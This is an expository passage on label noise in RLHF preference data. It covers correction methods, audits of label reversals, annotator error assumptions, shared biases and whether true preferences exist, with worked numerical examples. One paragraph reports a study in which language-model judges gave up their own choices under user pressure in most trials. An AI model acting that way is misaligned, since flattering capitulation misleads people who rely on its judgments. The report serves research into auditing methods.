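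Some reported error rates look like audit results but only count the labels an algorithm flagged. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports finding and fixing label errors in 11 datasets on harmful language, at an average rate of 6.16%, but notes that human annotators had not fully verified these errors. In the worked example, the method reversed 10,000 of the 100,000 labels, so a similar count would give an error rate of 10%, while the audit-based estimate of the original error rate is 17%.

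None of the preference-correction methods described earlier appears to include a blind human audit of its reversals. Yeh and Li read a sample of flagged pairs but did not estimate how often a reversal was right.

On a much larger scale, Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected 26 million preference pairs for training, then reversed labels among the 14 million they had discarded. Adding reversed pairs raised their best reward model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. The improvement suggests that many of the reversals were useful, but it does not show what fraction of them were correct.

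The same project collected human labels under its strict protocol, but these can't serve as an independent audit because the researchers had already used them to guide the language models that judged other pairs and to choose the best reward model. Auditors could instead judge a fresh random sample of 400 reversed pairs under the same protocol, with the labels hidden. If they were as accurate as the auditors in the worked example, their judgments could be used to estimate the precision to within about 5 points.

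## What must be true of the annotators for corrections and audits to work?

Corrections and audits both infer true preferences from judgements that people may have got wrong. Collecting more judgements doesn't always help, because different mixtures of errors and preferences can produce the same votes. Every method therefore has to assume something about the annotators.

### Which way round the labels go

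Votes alone cannot rule out the mirror-image solution, in which every label and every reliability is reversed, so choosing between the two solutions requires outside information. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) studies how to check a model's predicted probabilities using only error-prone labels. It shows that it is enough to know that one particular annotator chooses A more often when A is better than when B is better.

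An annotator's votes carry information if they choose the first response more often when it is better than when it is worse. This is a weaker condition than being right more than half the time in both cases. Suppose an annotator chooses the first response on 90% of pairs where it is better and on 60% of pairs where it is worse. They are usually wrong on the second group, but their votes still carry information because 90% is more than 60%.

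Most methods assume that annotators are generally better than chance. This assumption is plausible for a whole dataset but can fail for one kind of pair. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time when the worse response states a falsehood confidently. If they err independently, their majority vote is right on just 22% of those pairs, and adding similar annotators lowers that percentage further. Pairs with known answers can reveal the problem, but only if they include confident falsehoods.

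### Mistakes and differences in taste

Suppose 70% of annotators choose response A and 30% choose B. A person's true preference is the choice they would record if they made no slip, so it can differ between people. If a share q of people truly prefer A and a share ε of labels are flipped, the expected share of votes for A is (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q). Many combinations of q and ε give 70%.

| People who truly prefer A | Flip rate | Share of the B labels that are flips |
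|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 10% | 25% |
| 83% | 20% | 56% |
| 90% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

Which B labels should be reversed depends on which row is true. Every reversal would be a mistake if the first row is true and correct if the last row is. More votes on this pair would measure the 70% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which row is true.

Hanada and Futami prove a general version of this result for a single annotator. In their example, the same labels fit an annotator error rate of either 20% or 10%, and no amount of data from that annotator can show which is correct. The average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the true frequencies is 12.5 percentage points if the error rate is 20% and 15.6 if it is 10%.

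If the flip rate is the same for every pair, lopsided votes on other pairs can help, as in Okabe and colleagues' estimate for crystal preferences. A 98% vote on another pair would rule out every row of the table except the first. This inference fails if people make mistakes more often on close calls than on obvious ones.

#### How RE-PO's theorem avoids the problem

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO recovers an annotator's true reliability, but their theorem assumes that the language model is *perfectly calibrated*, meaning that its probability for each pair already equals the probability of the noise-free preference. The result is consistent with the table because this assumption removes the ambiguity by fixing the first column, which then determines the flip rate.

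The proof keeps the model's probabilities fixed and varies only the reliability η. If p is the model's probability for the recorded direction, the expected log-likelihood of an annotator's labels is the average of

log[ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

This average is a strictly concave function of η, so it has only one peak. The true reliability is a stationary point, so it must be the peak, and the EM updates converge to it from any starting value between 0 and 1. The only exception is when p is 50% for essentially every pair, because the average then equals log ½ whatever η is. Fixing the probabilities also rules out the mirror-image solution.

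Applying the theorem to the 70% vote shows how much the assumption matters. If the model gives A a probability of 90%, the best-fitting reliability η solves 0.9η + 0.1(1 − η) = 0.7, so η is 75% and a quarter of the labels are flips. If the model gives A a probability of 70%, η is 100% and none of the labels are flips, even though the votes are identical.

In practice, the model must learn its probabilities from the same noisy labels. If it learned to match the votes exactly, it would predict 70% and RE-PO would detect no annotator errors. Cao and colleagues call the assumption "intentionally idealized" and leave badly misaligned models to future work. Their experiments with deliberately added noise support the method when annotators differ in how often they err, but not in taste.

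On MultiPref, RE-PO gave some of the 227 annotators much lower reliabilities than the rest. Cao and colleagues describe these annotators as noisy. They may be careless, but someone who likes short answers when most people like long ones would also contradict the model often and receive a low reliability. The estimates also clustered slightly more tightly with Llama as the base model than with Mistral, although the annotators and labels were the same.

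#### Asking the same people again

People are unlikely to repeat a random slip but usually repeat a judgment based on taste, so having them judge the same items twice can help to separate the two. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed a dataset in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, the annotators reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

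In the fitted models, a typical label had about an 18% chance of disagreeing with the consensus, but only about a 7% chance of being later rejected by the annotator who gave it. Much of the disagreement therefore came from labels that the annotators did not consider mistakes. The 7% figure is uncertain because there were only four annotators, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 21%.

Labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of disagreeing with the consensus, but the annotators who gave those labels were, if anything, less likely to reject them later. Some of the ninefold increase is circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotators' behaviour. The contrast is still consistent with annotators interpreting ambiguous items differently more than making mistakes on them.

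Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether annotators share one standard of correctness. It models the probability that one person accepts another's label and estimates how much of the variation comes from the item, the labeller, the judge and the pairing of labeller and judge. If most of the variation comes from the items, the annotators probably share a standard and find some items hard. If certain people consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's, they probably have different standards. The researchers developed the test on sentence reasoning, and applying it to preference pairs would require a similar second round of judgements. A label can still be factually wrong when its author reaffirms it, as with repeated pairs in an audit.

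### Errors that depend on the content

Many corrections assume that an annotator's chance of erring depends only on which response is better, not on anything else about the pair. To see why, score a label as 1 if it favours A and 0 if it favours B. Let a be the probability that the annotator chooses A when B is better, and b the probability that they choose A when A is better. Hanada and Futami replace each label with

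corrected label = (label − a) / (b − a)

With a 20% error rate in both directions, a label for A becomes 1.33 and a label for B becomes −0.33. On pairs where A is better, the corrected labels average 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, which is the correct value. The audit formula makes the same adjustment to a share of labels, and robust DPO applies these two weights to its loss.

Now suppose the annotator errs on 10% of easy pairs and 30% of hard ones, and that half the pairs are easy. The average error rate is still 20%. On pairs where A is better, the corrected labels average 1.17 for easy pairs and 0.83 for hard ones, instead of 1. These errors cancel in the overall average but not within either group. An audit could report the right number of wrong labels for the whole dataset and still be misleading about the disputed comparisons.

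Errors on close calls can also damage training more than random errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF before training reward models. Reversing labels on the pairs with the largest margins left much of the reward signal intact, but reversing those on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. The smaller reward model's preferences changed on 40% of pairs when the reversed labels were close calls, compared with 23% when they were clear ones. A correction tested only on random flips may therefore work least well on close calls, where mistakes are most likely and most harmful.

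Length bias is a more specific failure. Suppose annotators err on 10% of pairs where the longer response is better and 30% of pairs where the shorter one is. If the responses appear in random order and the method records only whether the first or second one won, the annotators appear equally accurate whichever one is better, at about 80% if the two kinds of pair are equally common. If the method instead recorded whether the longer or shorter response won, the Dawid–Skene model could estimate the two error rates separately. This change requires no extra labels, but it handles only a bias that someone thought to look for.

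Organisers can use adjudicated pairs to test directly whether annotators' accuracy differs between pairs with large and small margins, or between pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is. If it does, they need separate error rates for these groups.

### Errors that annotators share

If the error rates are known, each annotator's corrected label is right on average, so the average over several annotators is too, even if they all err on the same pairs. Shared errors only make the result less precise. Estimating the error rates from the votes, however, depends on annotators making their mistakes independently, because a method such as Dawid–Skene treats agreement as evidence of accuracy.

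The table summarises the conditions Hanada and Futami found sufficient. Every workable case also needs annotators whose error rates do not depend on the content and whose votes carry some information.

| What the method starts with | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Known error rates | Nothing more |
| One annotator, unknown rates | No general solution |
| Two annotators, unknown rates | Independent errors, a known direction, and two groups of pairs in which A is better at different rates |
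| Three or more annotators, unknown rates | Independent errors and a known direction |

With two annotators, independence alone is not enough to determine how accurate each one is. Suppose responses A and B are each better in half the pairs, each annotator chooses each response half the time, and the annotators agree on 62% of pairs. One annotator could be right 90% of the time and the other 65%, or both could be right about 74.5% of the time. Dividing the pairs into two groups can determine the accuracies if A is better more often in one group than in the other. The groups can be based on a model's score, for example, even if the score is not well calibrated.

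With three annotators, such groups are unnecessary, but the votes cannot test the independence assumption. The model must estimate two error rates per annotator and the share of pairs on which A is better, which makes seven unknowns. The votes also supply seven numbers, because three yes-or-no votes can form eight patterns and the frequencies of those patterns must add up to 100%. The model can therefore fit many sets of votes perfectly even when its assumptions are false.

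In a hypothetical case, three annotators are each right 80% of the time. On 10% of pairs, a shared misconception leads all three to choose the wrong response, and on the rest they err independently about 11% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model fits their votes perfectly but estimates that each annotator is right 90% of the time. When all three agree, the model gives their label a 99.9% posterior probability of being correct, but the label is wrong on about 14% of those pairs.

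Setting each annotator's accuracy to 80% in the model would correct the estimated share of pairs on which A is better, but not the posterior for each pair. The posterior is calculated by multiplying the annotators' probabilities as if their errors were independent, so a unanimous label would still get a posterior of 98.5%. A developer can therefore estimate how many labels are wrong but not tell which ones to reverse.

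Checking for shared errors requires pairs with trusted answers. If two annotators each err on 20% of pairs independently, they should both be wrong on 4%, or 8 of 200 adjudicated pairs. In the example above, both would be wrong on about 22 of the 200. Some excess over 8 is likely even if annotators never influence one another, because they tend to find the same pairs hard.

A correction can still help when its assumptions are not guaranteed. Hanada and Futami tested theirs on photographs that three people had each labelled, after reducing the labels to "animal" or "vehicle". Adjusting a model's probabilities to match the average vote cut its calibration error against the votes from 2.8 to 0.5 percentage points, but increased its error against the dataset's original labels. Their correction increased the error against the votes and reduced it against the original labels. This result is encouraging,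 but whether a photograph shows an animal is much better defined than which answer is preferred.

### Auditors who share the correction's mistakes

An audit also works only if the auditors' mistakes are unrelated to the correction's mistakes. Suppose 80% of reversals are right and auditors are right 90% of the time. If they accept 10% of the wrong reversals, they agree with 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of all reversals, and the audit formula gives the correct precision of 80%.

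If the auditors find the correction's mistakes persuasive and accept half of the wrong reversals, agreement rises to 0.72 + 0.10 = 82%. The formula then gives a precision of (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 90%, so the audit misses half of the wrong reversals. If the auditors accepted 90% of the wrong reversals, the estimated precision would be 100%.

Auditing more pairs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 400 audited reversals, an estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the interval already excludes the true value of 80%. Golden questions would not reveal the problem if auditors answer 90% of them correctly and the questions do not resemble the correction's mistakes.

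#### Length bias

The most obvious preference that a correction and its auditors might share is for longer responses. Wu found that reward models relied on length more as their training labels became noisier. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed at random, which left no usable preference signal.

If a correction relied on such a model, auditors who like detail would approve many of the labels it wrongly reversed. Zhang and colleagues point out that people as a group often favour longer responses but frequently disagree about how much detail they want, so recruiting different auditors could change the result.

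Organisers can test whether auditors favour longer responses by estimating precision separately for reversals towards the longer response and reversals towards the shorter one. They need to measure the auditors' accuracy separately for each group, including on pairs in which the longer response is known to be worse. Experts can also rule on a random part of the audit, which serves the same purpose if they do not share the preference. A panel recruited and trained like the auditors might share it.

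#### Conditions that affect everyone

Annotators could also shift together because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distress changes what people reward in a response. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, scores depend on the annotator's state s:

P(A beats B in state s) = σ( r_A(s) − r_B(s) )

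The recorded votes average over the annotators' states when they voted. Suppose rested annotators prefer a direct answer to a reassuring one 60% of the time, while strained annotators do so 30% of the time. If half the votes come from strained annotators, the direct answer wins only 45% of comparisons. Collecting more votes under the same conditions would not recover the 60% rate.

If strain is common among annotators and pushes their judgements in one direction, it biases the average even when their states are independent. Correlated states also reduce precision. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two votes, 100 votes contain about as much information as 17 independent ones.

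Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and do not claim to have found such a shift in any dataset. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less about people who rank ordinary answers. Preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what annotators saw earlier. Developers could test the idea by giving the same pairs to people working under different conditions. Choosing auditors who work under different conditions from the original annotators is a useful precaution.

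#### Language models as auditors

Replacing human auditors with language models brings another risk if the prompt reveals which answer someone wants. Wu had language models choose between two responses and then explicitly pressured them to abandon their choice. Among the 13 models with a clean test, the median model gave in on 91% of trials. Several of these models reliably corrected the experimenter when calmly told they had made the opposite choice, so they could identify their own answer but did not defend it under pressure. Hiding the labels is therefore at least as important for AI auditors as for people.

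### Whether there is a true preference to recover

All the methods so far treat a flipped label as a departure from some true preference. This assumption makes sense when an annotator gets a fact wrong or misreads a response, but it holds less clearly for pairs on which people want different things or have no settled view.

#### Evidence from disagreement

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that taste and interpretation caused more disagreements between annotators than faults in the responses did. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

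Reward models tend not to reflect this uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models favoured one response almost as decisively on divisive pairs as on pairs with high agreement. One large public reward model gave the response scored as chosen an average probability of 76% on pairs that most annotators called ties, compared with 84% on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner.

A correction based on such a model can treat dissent as error. If the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 84%, a dissenting label from an annotator with a reliability of 80% has a 43% posterior probability of being correct, even if the annotator knows exactly what they want. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by training models to predict a distribution of rewards for each response instead of one number. Their models distinguished divisive pairs from agreed ones with an AUROC 0.16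 higher than that of standard reward models.

Assuming that every pair has a better response can also hurt training. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs whose responses had equal scores. As the share of ties grew, the win rate of PLC-DPO, which allows for ties, rose from 58.3% to 68.5% against ordinary DPO on the same data. At a 30% tie rate, RE-PO, which assumes that every pair has a noise-free winner, scored 51.6%. The methods differ in other ways, so allowing for ties may not explain the whole gap.

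#### Evidence that the question shapes the answer

Some people may have no preference until someone asks for one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of response:

- a *non-attitude*, where the annotator has no preference but answers anyway;
- a *constructed preference*, which the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems important;
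- a *measurement artifact*, such as a rating from someone who misunderstood the task;
- a *genuine preference*, which stays reasonably stable across times and wordings.

The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same prompt and response scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions do not describe annotations in general.

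People also rated the harmfulness of requests differently when the wording changed but the meaning didn't, with 17% of their ratings differing by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. However, people may have clearer preferences when they compare two responses side by side than when they give ratings.

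The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Reliability weighting, which gives consistent annotators more influence, would therefore make the dataset stricter as well as less noisy. Part of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

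Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and varied with the content and wording. They use this to argue against the common explanation that the annotators were not paying attention. However, repeating questions does not reveal whether annotators interpret them the same way. Someone who consistently reads "helpful" as informative and someone who consistently reads it as emotionally supportive will both pass a consistency test.

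Wu tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded preference. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a separate page. In 200 trials, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the switch in 91% of these trials. One participant chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

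The participants may still have had preferences. They could not see both responses while writing, and 40% showed some awareness of the switches during the study. Some explanations matched the original choice. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof that a label is right, even when an auditor writes it. Participants agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. If they and the original annotators erred equally often and independently, each would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

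#### Defining the target by protocol

One reply is that developers can define the true preference as an expert panel's ruling, and a flip as any label that contradicts it. A correction then does not need to recover a preference that already exists in anyone's mind.

This definition works only if the ruling is repeatable. Organisers can test that by giving a second panel the same pairs and instructions. If the panels often disagree, the protocol has not defined a clear target, and a label that contradicts one panel may match the other. Agreement between the panels shows that the standard is stable, but it could still be a poor standard.

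The main objection is that reversing labels to match a protocol can erase minority views. Suppose 60% of people prefer a gold necklace to a silver one, 40% prefer silver, and a dataset contains 100 similar pairs with one label each. If the protocol follows the majority, a perfect correction reverses the 40 silver labels. A model trained on the original labels would learn a 60% preference for gold, a margin of 0.41. A model trained on the corrected labels would learn that people always prefer gold. Auditors following the same protocol would approve every reversal, so the audit's measured precision would be 100%.

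Sometimes a developer needs one rule for everyone, but that rule need not follow the majority. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to refuse a request if any users think it should. A correction that follows the majority would reverse the minority labels that such a rule depends on.

An audit can reveal these choices by reporting how many auditors preferred each response before the panel ruled. Organisers could also show the original annotators a sample of their overruled labels, mixed with labels the panel upheld, and ask whether they would still choose the same response. The correction has mainly fixed mistakes if most annotators withdraw the overruled labels, but has mainly replaced their preferences with the panel's if most stand by them.
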